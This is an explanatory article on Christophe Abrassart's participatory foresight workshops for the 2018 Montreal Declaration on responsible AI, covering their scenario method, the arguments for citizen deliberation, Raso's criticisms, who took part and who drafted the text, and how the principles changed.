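# Christophe Abrassart on participatory foresight in AI governance, and the criticisms of the approach

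## Christophe Abrassart and the Montreal workshops of 2018

Christophe Abrassart is a professor of design at the Université de Montréal. He and Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the same university, directed the public workshops behind the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a statement of ten ethical principles that the university published in December 2018. Research institutes, engineers' associations and public bodies were producing many such texts at the time, mostly through experts. The Montreal organisers wanted the public to contribute to theirs. They gave participants short stories about AI set in Quebec in 2025, let them debate the problems in each story, and then asked what Quebec should do about those problems now.

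This is a form of participatory foresight, in which members of the public debate possible futures to decide what to do in the present. It met with doubts early on. In *Démarche et méthodologie*, the first part of the project's final report, Dilhac and Abrassart (2018) list questions from the public about what a declaration could change, who was writing it, and whether it was a rather vain academic exercise.

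Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons and try to reach a considered common position. A pollster might ask people whether they fear that AI will replace judges and record their answers. In deliberation, participants are also asked to give reasons for their answers, and in Montreal they were asked for a recommendation as well. Co-design means designing a service, rule or institution together with the people it will affect. The organisers used the term co-construction for the whole process of drafting principles and recommendations through workshops of citizens, experts and interested organisations.

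In *La prospective stratégique pour imaginer les transitions socio-écologiques*, a talk on climate policy in cities, Abrassart (2022) described a scenario as a story that helps people explore a possible future and design better policies, whether or not they believe it will come true. He distinguished foresight (*prospective* in French) from weather-style forecasting, the live tracking that a traffic app does, the extension of current trends and science fiction. In the next step, backcasting, participants start from the future situation and reason backwards to the measures that would lead towards it or away from it.

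Abrassart worked on cities and ecological design before turning to AI. According to ScholarLink's *Dr. Christophe Abrassart*, a biography on an aggregator site, Abrassart joined the university's School of Design in late 2011, after more than ten years of research, auditing and consulting on ecodesign, corporate social responsibility and foresight, and became an associate professor in June 2018. Abrassart co-directs the Lab Ville Prospective, a group in the Faculty of Planning that uses stories about the future to rethink urban life. Its projects before the Declaration included one on a circular economy for Montreal in 2026 and another on life within 250 metres of home in the Rosemont–La Petite-Patrie district in 2037.

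In 2015 Abrassart also published an article with Philippe Gauthier, Sébastien Proulx and Marie D. Martel on two co-design projects in the renovation of Montreal's public libraries. A common idea at the time was the library as a "third place", neither home nor work, where people meet, learn and borrow tools as well as books. Dilhac and Abrassart cite the article to explain why they took the AI workshops into libraries, and Martel later joined the Declaration's scientific team.

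Abrassart's current work has moved back towards the environment. Obvia, Quebec's observatory on the social effects of AI, lists him and Stéphane Roche as co-leads of its research group on digital sobriety, which studies the ecological design of digital systems and which of their uses should take priority within planetary limits. Staged fiction remains part of this work. The events on the group's page include a mock trial of a company called WeLive AI for environmental damage, which drew more than 200 participants.

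### From the preliminary version to the Declaration

The project opened on 2 and 3 November 2017 with a forum at Montreal's Palais des congrès. On the second day the organisers presented the preliminary version of the Declaration, which was based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Nine people, including Dilhac but not Abrassart, had written it. According to Dilhac and Abrassart, the text was deliberately schematic and uncontroversial, to leave the public room to interpret and complete it.

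The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* dates the events that followed. About thirty students at a winter school took part in the first workshop on 16–18 February 2018. The first library session was on 3 March, followed by full-day sessions in Montreal on 13 March and Quebec City on 6 April. The team released interim results on 14 June, held another full-day session in Paris on 9 October, and launched the finished Declaration, now with ten principles, on 4 December.

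Summaries usually give about fifteen workshops and more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders. Dilhac and Abrassart say in one passage that the workshops took place within three months, and in another that they ran between February and October. The difference is probably not an error. The dated list has fourteen workshops and discussions from mid-February to the end of April, two of them in an undergraduate course, and the Paris event brings the total to fifteen. In testimony available on openparliament.ca, Dilhac told a Canadian parliamentary committee that there were over 20 public events in eight months, a figure that includes discussion seminars.

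Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* lists different roles for the project's two directors: Dilhac led the committee that developed the Declaration, and Abrassart led "Citizen Deliberation and Co-construction" (the workshops). They shared the lead on analysis and recommendations with Pascale Lehoux, a professor of public health.

Authorship of the written record is more tangled, and it matters for deciding whose view a passage expresses. The university's repository credits Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino (2018) with the complete *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence*; Nathalie Voarino, then a doctoral candidate in bioethics, was the project's scientific coordinator. Individual parts carry other names:

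- The Declaration itself is the work of a scientific team. The credits in Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) list eighteen people, including Abrassart, Dilhac and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.
- Part 1, on the approach and the method, has two signatories, Dilhac and Abrassart. Its arguments are therefore Dilhac's as much as Abrassart's.
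- Part 3, on the results of the winter workshops, comes from Voarino, Vézy and colleagues (2018), in *Rapport des résultats des ateliers de coconstruction de l'hiver*. Abrassart is not among its four writers.
- Part 4, Université de Montréal's *La coconstruction de l'automne 2018* (2018), has three writers: Voarino, Abrassart and Camille Vézy, a doctoral candidate in communication.
- Part 5, on the online questionnaire and written submissions, is by an ethics adviser alone: Gibert (2018), in *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus*.

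### How a workshop ran

Most of the public sessions were citizen cafés, three-hour meetings in public libraries that anyone could attend. The standard timetable began with half an hour on what AI is and which ethical questions it raises. Participants then split into three or four groups of six to ten, each with a facilitator and a theme such as health or education. The groups talked for two hours, then everyone met again to compare results. The organisers kept each person at a single table so that the deliberation could go deeper, whereas in an ordinary "world café" people change tables at intervals and carry ideas from one conversation to the next.

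The full-day sessions ran from 8:30 to 16:30 and brought together citizens, experts and representatives of interested organisations. Teams spent the morning on the problems of 2025, reported to the whole room, and worked on recommendations after lunch. A smaller session in Paris followed the same model, with 26 people at three tables.

Both formats used the same materials. Each table had a scenario and a poster for recording its discussion, and each participant had a booklet with the seven principles of the preliminary version, a glossary, and a list of types of recommendation with examples. A team of nine, including both directors, wrote the scenarios, and participants debated eighteen of them between February and May 2018. The longer scenarios combined a problem in some sector, a person living with it in 2025, a particular AI technique and the data it learns from, and one or more ethical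 issues. Voarino and colleagues count 45 tables across the winter workshops: twelve on health, eleven on smart cities and connected objects, nine on education, eight on courts and predictive policing, and five on work.

The work at a table had three steps.

1. Participants named the ethical issues that the story raised for 2025. Each wrote ideas on sticky notes, the group discussed them, and it then chose three priorities.
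2. They proposed measures for 2018–2020 that would prepare Quebec for those issues. This is the backcasting step. A measure could be a law, a label, a training course, a new public body or a research programme.
3. They wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper from 2020, the *Journal de l'IA responsable*, announcing the launch of one measure.

To report a launch in 2020 in the newspaper, a group had to say who was running the initiative and what it consisted of. Dilhac and Abrassart also wanted participants to get a feel for how long collective action takes. The timetables do not fit the three-step scheme perfectly, since the café version has no separate slot for recommendations and the full-day version has none for the front page. Still, the two tables that Dilhac and Abrassart describe at length, one from each format, completed all three steps.

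### Eight citizens and the autonomous car

One of those tables met for three hours in a Montreal public library. Its eight members were citizens interested in new technology who also walked or cycled with their families.

Their scenario takes place in the autumn of 2025, in a pilot zone covering two Montreal districts. Autonomous cars drive there at 25 km/h, slowly enough to protect everyone on the street. At rush hour they may drive at 50 km/h on a few main roads, where the city has put up barriers to keep pedestrians from crossing. The cars run in "altruistic" mode, which protects the greatest number of people even at the passenger's expense. Cyclists who resent the loss of public space hold protest rides and throw themselves in front of the cars, confident that the cars will avoid hitting them.

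In the full version of the story, Robin, a computer specialist, has secretly switched his partner Samia's car to "selfish" mode out of love. When a protester named Laurène jumps the barrier, the car does not react as she expects. The technicians at the traffic control centre have not slowed it down either, and she is severely injured.

The group began by sorting sticky notes under the principles of the preliminary version. Under autonomy, people asked whether humans would become too dependent on the cars and whether AI would limit freedom of movement. Under well-being, someone worried that autonomous cars leave much less room for spontaneity. Under democracy and justice, someone asked whether roads would look different in poor and well-off neighbourhoods, and someone else asked whether only the best-placed residents would enjoy the smooth traffic. Under privacy, the question was whether anyone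 could trace everybody's journeys, and under responsibility, it was who answers for the accident. The question of whether someone could hack a whole fleet fitted none of the seven principles, so the participants added security as a principle of their own.

After nearly 45 minutes they voted by placing coloured stickers on the notes, and three priorities emerged. The first was security, because a centralised system keeps traffic flowing for everyone but is also easy to attack. The second was justice, because they feared that the cars' settings would vary with social class, with a VIP setting for some and a worse one for journeys in poor districts. For the third, the group merged the principles of well-being and autonomy to cover the loss of spontaneous travel and free movement, along with constant geolocation.

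The group then proposed six measures, of which Dilhac and Abrassart report three. One was training in collective vigilance, modelled on the driving licence. Another was a committee of several parties to deal democratically with incidents and injustices, which the group insisted should have the power to decide. The third was a review of the city's urban plan during the transition to autonomous cars.

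The front page, dated 13 March 2020, announced the "first workshop in autonomous mobility literacy". In the story, Quebec's public libraries have launched a course on using autonomous vehicles. It includes test sessions and covers vigilance, a code of conduct, the rules of the road, algorithm settings, and how pedestrians, bicycles, cars and trucks share the street. It also teaches people how to get involved in the city's decision-making committee, so the course combines two of the three measures.

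Dilhac and Abrassart were pleased with this table. They argue that justice, well-being and autonomy come up much less often in debates about autonomous cars than security, responsibility and privacy, though they cite no survey of those debates. They contrast the result with the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that frames the ethics of such cars as a choice of whom to spare in a crash.

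The scenario prompted some of the citizens' ideas. Its writers had chosen street-sharing as the theme and noted "justice" as the ethical issue it should raise. The library course also had an obvious prompt, since the group was sitting in a library. But the scenario does not explain two of the group's choices. Its justice problem is a conflict between cyclists and cars, while the group chose the gap between rich and poor neighbourhoods, which the story does not mention. The group also left responsibility out of its priorities, although the story ends with an injured cyclist and at least two parties to blame. The organisers picked this table as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how the average table went.

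The second table they describe met for a full day in Montreal and consisted of nearly ten researchers and other specialists on work, plus one citizen who had already attended a library workshop. Their scenario concerned a green logistics company with 3,000 employees in Montreal, where automation could eliminate 1,000 jobs and change another 1,000. The votes were spread so evenly that the group had to write its three priorities as a synthesis.

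On its front page, dated 18 February 2020, a joint interministerial committee announces four programmes, including an insurance fund of 2 billion dollars, funded by AI's productivity gains, and a digital literacy fund of 10 billion over five years. These plans are far larger in scale than a library course. However, the specialists had more than twice as long as the eight citizens, so the difference may be due as much to the extra time as to their expertise.

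## Why combine public deliberation with design-led foresight

The Montreal method combines public deliberation with design-led foresight, but each can be done without the other. A city can ask residents to deliberate about a current problem, and specialists can write scenarios without consulting residents. Nantel (2025), in *Participation publique dans les projets d'IA et de numérique*, reproduces a figure in which Abrassart classifies methods of dialogue by whether organisers consult people or design with them, and by whether the problem is current or still unknown. In this scheme, participatory foresight is co-design applied to problems that are still unknown. A defence of it has to explain both why the public should be involved and why the discussion should start from the future.

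### The case for asking citizens

Dilhac and Abrassart argue that because AI affects everyone's life, everyone should have a say in which uses of it are desirable. They also argue that these decisions can involve choosing between values. Suppose a medical app could cure serious illnesses more effectively by using personal data that patients never agreed to share. Deciding whether to allow it means deciding whether well-being or consent should come first. A computer scientist can explain what the app does with the data, but that does not settle the question. Dilhac and Abrassart think this kind of choice belongs to all members of a democratic society, not to a minority, even an expert one.

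Dilhac and Abrassart also discuss Melody, a chatbot that diagnoses illnesses from the symptoms a user describes on a phone. It could be useful where doctors are scarce, but a society could instead spend the money on training more doctors. They argue that better diagnoses from the chatbot would not settle which to choose, because people would still have to ask what they lose when the doctor is a machine.

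Experts keep a role in this scheme. Specialists in computing, health or law supply information. Ethicists oversee the conditions of the discussion, clarify the issues, and tell participants which arguments they know to be mistaken or biased. Dilhac and Abrassart call these tasks modest, but the last one gives ethicists considerable power, since they decide which arguments are faulty. Dilhac and Abrassart accept that experts have biases too, such as overconfidence when they predict where their field is going, so they had experts take part in the workshops as citizens. This should also weaken the authority that experts gain from knowing more than the other participants.

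Critics of public participation usually object that the public is ignorant, or that demagogues will exploit its prejudices and turn it against minorities. Dilhac and Abrassart cite Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* and Ilya Somin's *Democracy and Political Ignorance* as recent examples of such scepticism. They reply that nobody can remove prejudice from individuals, experts included, but that a group can overcome it under four conditions:

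- The group needs epistemic diversity, meaning members of different social backgrounds, genders, generations and ethnic origins. This is partly a matter of democratic inclusion, but each person also brings a different view of the subject.
- Participants need relevant and reliable information before they start. Without it they may amplify one another's mistakes.
- Someone or something has to moderate the discussion. People tend to accept only what confirms their beliefs, and a group that begins wary of AI may end up hostile to it. A facilitator can help, and so can an unexpected event written into the scenario.
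- Organisers need to repeat the exercise with many small groups, because nobody can meet the other conditions with millions of people at once.

One café gives some support to the first condition. On 25 April 2018, at the Maison d'Haïti in Montreal, secondary-school students and retirees discussed a scenario about a smart refrigerator. They talked about authenticity, cooking as something people do for one another, and the "touch of love" in a meal. According to Dilhac and Abrassart, these issues had not come up in the other types of consultation that used the same scenario. But the café also had a different format, with a very short story and a freer discussion, so the mix of people may not fully explain the difference. Opening a café to anyone also doesn't guarantee a diverse group.

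### Condorcet's jury theorem

Dilhac and Abrassart also claim that groups can judge more accurately than individuals. They rely on the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns a vote between a right answer and a wrong one. If each voter is right more than half the time and decides independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy grows with the size of the group.

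Suppose that each voter is right with probability 0.6. Among three voters, the chance that all are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With eleven voters, that probability rises to about 0.75. If each voter is instead right with probability 0.4, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. The probability is 0.352 with three voters and about 0.25 with eleven.

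That last case is the mathematical version of the charge of ignorance. Dilhac and Abrassart respond that although organisers cannot ensure that everyone in a very large group is right more than half the time, people in a small group with good information and moderation can become more competent by talking. They concede that discussion breaks the condition of independence; Condorcet did not want voters to communicate because he feared manipulation. To recover the advantage of numbers, Dilhac and Abrassart propose many separate groups instead of one large one.

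If eleven people vote independently and each has a 0.6 probability of being right, the majority is right with a probability of about 0.75. Discussion can remove this gain. In the extreme case, the eleven talk until they all adopt the same opinion, and the group is only as likely to be right as that opinion. Discussion would then beat a silent vote only if it made the shared opinion right more than about 75% of the time, which it may do. Dilhac and Abrassart state that well-run deliberation guarantees the required competence, but they offer no before-and-after measurement of participants' judgement to support this.

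Separate tables restore some independence, because people at one table do not hear the arguments at another. However, all the participants used the same booklet, so a gap in it could push every table in the same direction, and adding more tables would not correct this. Dilhac and Abrassart report that all the tables agreed on three priorities: legal provisions, training for everyone, and independent bodies to manage AI. This agreement is less impressive because everyone had the same list of possible measures.

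A more basic difficulty is that the theorem requires a right answer, and Dilhac and Abrassart themselves write that one cannot hope for single, definitive solutions to conflicts between values. If so, it is unclear what it would mean for a voter to have a 0.6 probability of being right about whether well-being should come before consent. The theorem fits factual questions better, such as whether a hacker could take over a fleet of cars. Even for those questions it is only a loose analogy, since participants at the tables debated eighteen different scenarios and never voted on a common question.

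The case for the workshops is stronger without Condorcet's argument that groups judge better than individuals. A retiree who points out how a smart refrigerator might change family cooking contributes to the discussion whether or not anyone votes. And if everyone should have a say in choices between values, that holds even when groups judge no better than individuals.

### The case for starting from the future

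Dilhac and Abrassart describe their approach as a forward-looking form of applied ethics. People look for the controversies a technology might cause while there is still time to influence it. Dilhac and Abrassart warn that if people put this off, they may return to it when it is too late to change the technology's course.

The full story behind the workshop on the green logistics company is about this kind of delay. Nabila, one of the founders, wants to save jobs by opening a data-processing subsidiary with a large web company. Jean-Raymond, the union representative, objects that such companies underpay people who label data for 15 hours a day, and would prefer a cooperative. They have raised these issues with management several times since 2023. They would have liked advice from a public service but did not know whom to ask. By January 2025, the investors are pressing for the quick deal.

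Backcasting turns that regret into the practical question of what Quebec should set up in 2018–2020 so that people like Nabila and Jean-Raymond have somewhere to go. The specialists at the table proposed a government committee, among other things. The story made the need for action clear, but it also nearly supplied the answer.

Co-design is supposed to help counter narrow framing, which Dilhac and Abrassart call "paradigm bias". They give the example of the Moral Machine, arguing that people who look only at its crash dilemmas will miss other questions about driverless cars, such as who gets to use the street. They similarly criticize transport designers who think only in terms of speed and distance.

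Their own street-sharing scenario is broader, although it also ends with a crash. More importantly, visitors to the Moral Machine can only pick one of the outcomes on offer, while workshop participants could propose a new institution. They could also add a principle when an issue fitted none of those in the booklet, as the car table did with security.

This freedom makes the exercise harder. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) considers processes in which citizens build proposals together much more complex and difficult to achieve than deliberative polls, which record what informed citizens think. Participants in Montreal's citizen cafés tried to build proposals together in three hours.

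### Digital sobriety and the future of 2050

Abrassart argued for foresight again in a webinar on 12 March 2025 about discussing AI with people new to the subject. Nantel reports that he called foresight "a sort of detour through the future" that helps people make better plans today, and repeated that it is neither prediction nor science fiction. He recommended it for complex subjects with uncertain consequences, such as the digital and ecological transitions.

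Abrassart and Marie D. Martel presented the webinar's main example, which was how participatory foresight could help public libraries teach people about the environmental impact of digital technology. Nantel names Martel, but not Abrassart, as a co-researcher on the project of citizen conversations in libraries, so this evidence does not support crediting him with the project.

His connection with another set of scenarios is clearer. Obvia's *Pourquoi la sobriété numérique ?* (2024), a briefing note prepared with Abrassart and Stéphane Roche, announces that their research group is developing four scenarios of digital sobriety in Quebec in 2050. The group planned to debate them in 2025, including in public libraries, using the Montreal procedure with a horizon of 25 years instead of seven. After each debate, participants would work back to what Quebec could start that same year, from public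 policies and research programmes to citizens' own initiatives.

The group started from a French study by the ecological transition agency ADEME and the telecoms regulator Arcep, which compared four futures for 2050. Greenhouse gas emissions from digital technology fell by 45% under strong sobriety. They rose by 183% in a future that relied on green technology without sobriety, and by 372% in one that digitised everything it could. The four Quebec scenarios all explore ways of reorganising digital life to fit within planetary limits. Library visitors can therefore compare kinds of sobriety, but they cannot compare these with a Quebec that rejected it. The French figures give a reason for leaving that future out, but the writers made this choice before the public took part.

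Obvia's AI Trial, a mock trial of WeLive AI, resembles the Tribunal for Future Generations, one of the formats in Abrassart's 2025 figure. Arcep (2025) says the French media company Usbek & Rica designed that format as a conference staged like a trial, to give future generations a voice. Obvia does not credit the AI Trial to Abrassart personally. The trial's public question was whether AI is destroying the environment. A trial on that question can draw a crowd and test the evidence, but it ends in a verdict rather than the kind of plan that backcasting produces.

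### Does the future distract from the present?

Jennifer Raso (2024), a law professor at McGill University, warns in *Responsible AI* that projects such as the Montreal Declaration separate the future effects of AI from its past and present ones. Harm then appears to be something that may happen once AI has been developed, although public authorities already use algorithms in decisions about borders and social benefits. Evidence of existing problems was available when the workshops took place. Raso cites, for instance, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 work on unequal accuracy in commercial gender classification software.

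Raso also gives a technical reason for discussing past and future together. An AI system that learns from the records of earlier systems will repeat their biases and may intensify them, so people who discuss only the future system can miss where its faults come from. Raso suspects that the consultations encouraged this, because they "seem to have" dealt with abstract hypotheticals rather than tools in use, such as facial recognition or risk assessment.

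The scenarios show that this suspicion is only partly right. In one, police arrest Alexandre as a precaution after a system combines his personal data and classes him as a potential risk. In another, an algorithm gives Sylvia an 80% chance of reoffending within two years and recommends two years in prison and a 10,000-dollar fine. The judge prefers a new rehabilitation programme, which the algorithm cannot assess because it has no past data on it. So participants did discuss risk assessment, including its dependence on old records. But the difficulty in Sylvia's case is missing data about a new option. Raso is more concerned with data that carry old injustices against whole groups, which her story does not mention.

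Dilhac and Abrassart also discuss history, noting that decision algorithms spread from the 1950s, especially in medicine, and already raised questions about responsibility and who has the final say. But a passage in their introduction supports Raso's complaint that the Declaration treats technological progress as inevitable. There, they tell critics of technology that deploring its effects will neither stop innovation nor change its direction, and ask them to join the deliberation instead.

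The five scenarios published in full have the same tendency. In four of them the system is already running when the story begins, and in the fifth, competition forces the company to adopt AI. Participants could still object to the technology as such, but they had to bring up refusal themselves. Some defended a right to refuse AI tools without being shut out of society.

Raso wants such projects to include more critics of technology and to allow open dissent. Dilhac and Abrassart accept that deliberation can end in reasoned disagreement, but a workshop poster had space for only three priorities and one front page. Abrassart does not appear to have published a reply to Raso. The objection does not rule out backcasting. Organisers could pair each invented case with a documented one, and ask what would have prevented the documented case as well as what might prevent the invented one.

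### The scenarios after 2025

The organisers' scenarios were set in 2025, so they can now be compared with events. Several were poor forecasts. In the autumn of 2025, Montreal had no two-district zone organised around driverless cars, and Health Canada was not combining everyone's step counts, social media posts and medical history in a worldwide "health cloud". The health cloud comes from the story of Olivier, who learns that one of his 126 "digital twins" has been diagnosed with depression.

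Sylvia's story, in which an algorithm recommends prison terms, was wrong about the technology's role but close on the issue. The Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial of AI agents with 22 judges. Of the 19 who answered the final survey, 84% said they had kept their professional autonomy, and none reported that AI had influenced a judicial decision, though people do not always notice what has influenced them. The scenario's stated ethical issue was autonomy and critical knowledge in decision-making, and eight years later the court was asking judges about autonomy. The court also found that an agent for citations had made something up, which confirmed that judges need to check its answers.

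The largest omission from the scenarios is the general-purpose chatbot. In 2018 Dilhac and Abrassart wrote that people could usually spot a chatbot within minutes, and that intelligent machines remained tools for well-defined tasks. Their eighteen scenarios follow that view, with separate systems for hiring, homework and the refrigerator. The nearest to a modern chatbot is Nao, which helps a lecturer prepare a presentation and updates it as students react. By December 2024, Obvia was describing massive worldwide use of generative AI, which produces text and images on request. People now use a single chatbot for many of the jobs the scenarios gave to separate machines.

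Abrassart would judge the scenarios by whether they help people design better policies, not by accuracy alone, and they do better on that test. The questions about Melody, such as who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis and whether the patient understands it, apply just as well when someone describes symptoms to a general chatbot.

The remedies are harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. Dilhac and Abrassart mention the library of trusted health apps run by Britain's National Health Service, which can remove an app that lacks sufficient guarantees. That works for a product sold as a health app, but a chatbot that also writes essays and computer code does not fit neatly into such a library. The workshops had divided AI by sector in much the same way.

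The scenarios' framing did not dictate what participants thought. In the five full scenarios, the writers' examples of ethical issues were privacy in two, justice in two, and autonomy with critical knowledge in one. Across the workshops, participants gave the highest priority to responsibility, which was not one of those examples. They found it easier to identify new issues within a story than to foresee a product that no story contained.

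A scenario's accuracy still affects its usefulness, because backcasting leads people to spend money and effort now. If Quebec's libraries had launched the course on driverless cars in 2020, as the citizens' front page imagined, they would have trained people for a city that still did not exist five years later. The specialists' 10-billion-dollar fund for digital literacy depended much less on which machines arrived. During backcasting, participants could also ask whether a measure would still be worth having if the scenario turned out to be wrong.

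## Who took part, who wrote the text, and how it compares with expert-drafted principles

Anyone could attend a citizen café. The organisers recruited researchers and professionals through university faculties, research centres and their networks, and everyone else through the websites and social media of the project's partners. According to Dilhac and Abrassart, the libraries' local recruitment made the most difference.

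### The people at the tables

Dilhac and Abrassart report near parity between men and women (122 and 105). Most participants were aged 19 to 34, and a large majority had post-secondary education.

Those counts cover 227 people, while the project claims more than 500 participants. The same counts appear in the interim report published in June (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018), so they leave out the autumn events. The gap is probably smaller than it looks. If each of the 45 winter tables seated six to ten people, 270 to 450 people took part in the winter events, and the counts would cover at least half of them. But people who fill in a form may differ from those who skip it.

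The other ways of taking part attracted more specialised groups. At the Paris session, which Université de Montréal profiles separately, the table on fake news in elections had seven researchers, experts and students in fields such as ethics, machine learning and political science. About 50 elected officials and employees from various unions met in Montreal on 17 October, according to the Montréal Declaration site. Another 83 people answered a 35-question online questionnaire, and Gibert notes that several of them already knew a lot about AI.

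### What an unrepresentative group can and cannot do

An obvious objection is that the participants were volunteers, and in Montreal they were mostly young and well educated. People who live on social benefits, read with difficulty or have no internet connection are less likely to take part, although an algorithm may well help decide their cases. They would have raised other problems and ranked them differently. If a government then treats the result as the voice of citizens, it gives more influence to people who already have a lot of it.

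The organisers themselves called for epistemic diversity, which makes this concern harder to dismiss. Their published profile of participants covers sex, age, education and sector of work, but not income or ethnic origin, so readers cannot check whether the groups were as mixed as intended. The group that discussed autonomous cars fell short of this mix because everyone in it walked or cycled, and including a taxi driver might have changed the discussion.

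The choice of topics also affected the results. All five tables on work made justice a priority, but justice ranked behind responsibility, autonomy and privacy overall. Twelve tables discussed health, and ten of those chose responsibility, which ranked first overall. With more tables on work and fewer on health, people with the same opinions could have produced a different ranking.

Choosing participants by lot (sortition) is a common remedy for self-selection. Nantel describes two French cases. In 2022 the city of Rennes created a permanent citizens' council on responsible digital technology, with thirty residents selected by lot. They give opinions on subjects the city proposes or they choose themselves. Montpellier selected forty residents in the same way for a citizens' convention on AI. Their recommendations led to both a city strategy on data and AI and an advisory ethics committee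 for sensitive projects.

A lottery can reach people who would never look for an event about AI, but it does not guarantee a group that represents the city. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, there is about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that thirty names drawn purely at random will include nobody from that minority. With forty names, the chance is about 13%. Organisers can reduce this problem by setting quotas for age, sex or district, but people can still decline the invitation, and those who accept are probably more interested than average.

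Dilhac and Abrassart say their groups were diverse but do not claim they were statistically representative. They address the problem of numbers by holding many small sessions. They also point to several cafés that two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran outside the libraries, including the one at the Maison d'Haïti. Dilhac and Abrassart describe the people who came as keen to take part in public debate but seldom asked to.

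This is a good answer if the purpose is to collect arguments, since a point can be worth hearing even if few people in Quebec agree with it. It is a weaker answer when the organisers report how many participants held a view. For example, they report that most participants wanted AI to remain a tool, but this is weak evidence of what Quebecers in general want if most participants were young graduates. More sessions would not solve this, because recruiting through the same channels tends to bring in the same kinds of people.

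In their summary, the organisers Dilhac and Abrassart speak of recommendations with "strong" democratic legitimacy, but in the chapter on method they say only that the process confers "a certain" legitimacy. The weaker wording is easier to defend. An open process gives people a chance to object and produces reasons that officials can be asked to answer, but it does not entitle anyone to speak for people who did not take part.

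Nantel lists waiting for ideal representativeness as a common trap in public participation, which is a fair defence of starting with volunteers. But in the same document, Nantel recommends seeking out the people furthest from public debate, to avoid amplifying voices that are already loud. Abrassart does not appear to have published a comparison of open recruitment with sortition.

### Who held the pen

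Even a perfectly representative group would have had limited control over the Declaration, because other people wrote it. Nine people wrote the preliminary version: four philosophers and ethicists, two computer scientists, a law professor, a professor of public health, and Guillaume Chicoisne of IVADO, a Montreal institute for data science and AI. Four of them (Chicoisne, Dilhac, Martin Gibert and Pascale Lehoux) are also listed as workshop participants. This fits the decision to have experts take part as citizens, but it means some participants were discussing a text they had helped write.

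After the workshops, committees of researchers and professionals developed the proposals and drafted the recommendations. Dilhac and Abrassart say that the committees remained faithful to what the workshops had proposed, but that the Declaration is not simply a record of what people said there. It also draws on online answers, written submissions and expert round tables. The drafters had no ready-made formula for selecting the principles, and tried to cover the priority issues, balance the values and keep the whole coherent. The credits in Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* attribute the writing to a university team that drew on the public consultation.

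"Co-construction" therefore suggests more shared authorship than there was. Nantel reproduces a scale of participation from the Institut du Nouveau Monde, a Quebec organisation that specialises in the subject. Its five levels are information, consultation, dialogue, deliberation and co-decision. Workshop participants reached deliberation. Co-decision would have given them a share in the final choice, but Dilhac and Abrassart describe no stage at which participants could approve or reject the wording. Dilhac himself made a more modest claim to the parliamentary committee, telling it that the document was produced through "the consultation of various stakeholders" (openparliament.ca).

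The organisers also decided how to summarise what participants had said, and their summaries changed. In June, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable reported that most participants wanted the final decision to remain with a human. In the December version, Dilhac and Abrassart add the condition that fundamental interests are at stake. In the June summary, participants also considered "more coercive" legal measures to limit companies' influence. The December summary keeps the idea of limiting large companies but drops the coercive measures. Later sessions or a second reading of the notes may explain these changes, but someone who read only the final report would think participants had been more moderate.

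The claim that all the tables agreed on three priorities also conflicts with the project's own figures. In the detailed count by Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 34 of the 45 tables proposed legal provisions, 29 proposed training, and 26 proposed institutions or other actors. Only one of the nine education tables proposed an institution or other actor.

### From seven principles to ten

Gibert matches each value in the preliminary version with the new principles related to it. The label "publicity", meaning openness to public scrutiny, does not appear among the final ten principles. Its subject matter is now under democratic participation, so the table uses that name.

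| Preliminary version (2017) | Related principles in the Declaration (2018) |
|---|---|
| Well-being | Well-being, sustainable development, prudence |
| Autonomy | Respect for autonomy |
| Justice | Equity, solidarity, diversity inclusion |
| Privacy | Protection of privacy and intimacy |
| Knowledge | Democratic participation, prudence |
| Democracy | Democratic participation, diversity inclusion |
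| Responsibility | Responsibility, prudence |

Justice and knowledge lost their separate headings, and five new ones appeared: equity, diversity inclusion, prudence, sustainable development and solidarity.

The workshops' influence is easiest to see in the principle of sustainable development. The environment was not one of the five winter themes. One participant complained that people were forgetting it, and mentioned the energy used to store excessive amounts of data. Online, the organisers had asked whether an AI should manage a lake, a forest or the atmosphere, so they had thought of AI as a way to look after nature. But Gibert's summary of the answers to a more general question about well-being includes a warning about AI's own ecological footprint. The final principle deals with that footprint, including the energy use of data centres, electronic waste and the extraction of raw materials.

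The Declaration's principles of equity and diversity inclusion came from splitting justice in two. Participants had used "justice" for two concerns. One was discrimination and the pressure to fit people into a few standard profiles. The other was whether AI's benefits would reach everyone or widen the gap between rich and poor. The two principles roughly follow this division, although the ban on discriminatory systems is under equity.

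The prudence principle grew out of worries about trust, reliability and security. The car table had added security as a separate principle, and the Declaration covers it under prudence. Under this principle, systems must meet strict requirements for reliability, security and integrity before they go on the market.

Explicability is the demand that people should be able to understand an automated decision. The interim report had suggested making it a separate principle called transparency, but the drafters put most of it under democratic participation, where some clauses closely resemble what participants said. Participants at one table at the Mordecai-Richler library asked for decisions to be explained in natural language. In the version of the Declaration published by Université de Montréal, decisions affecting a person's life, quality of life or reputation should be justifiable in language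 that person understands. Participants also warned twice that openness could help hackers. Under the Declaration, the code of public decision-making algorithms is open to everyone, except where misuse would pose a high risk of serious danger.

Solidarity was not among the new principles that the interim report drew from the workshops, but participants in every sector worried about losing human contact, such as the bond between doctor and patient. Much of the solidarity principle addresses this worry. Under it, AI should not replace people in work that depends on good human relationships, and health systems should respect patients' ties with family and staff. It seems that the drafters supplied the heading and that much of the content came from participants. A clause against encouraging cruelty to lifelike robots has no obvious source in the workshop results.

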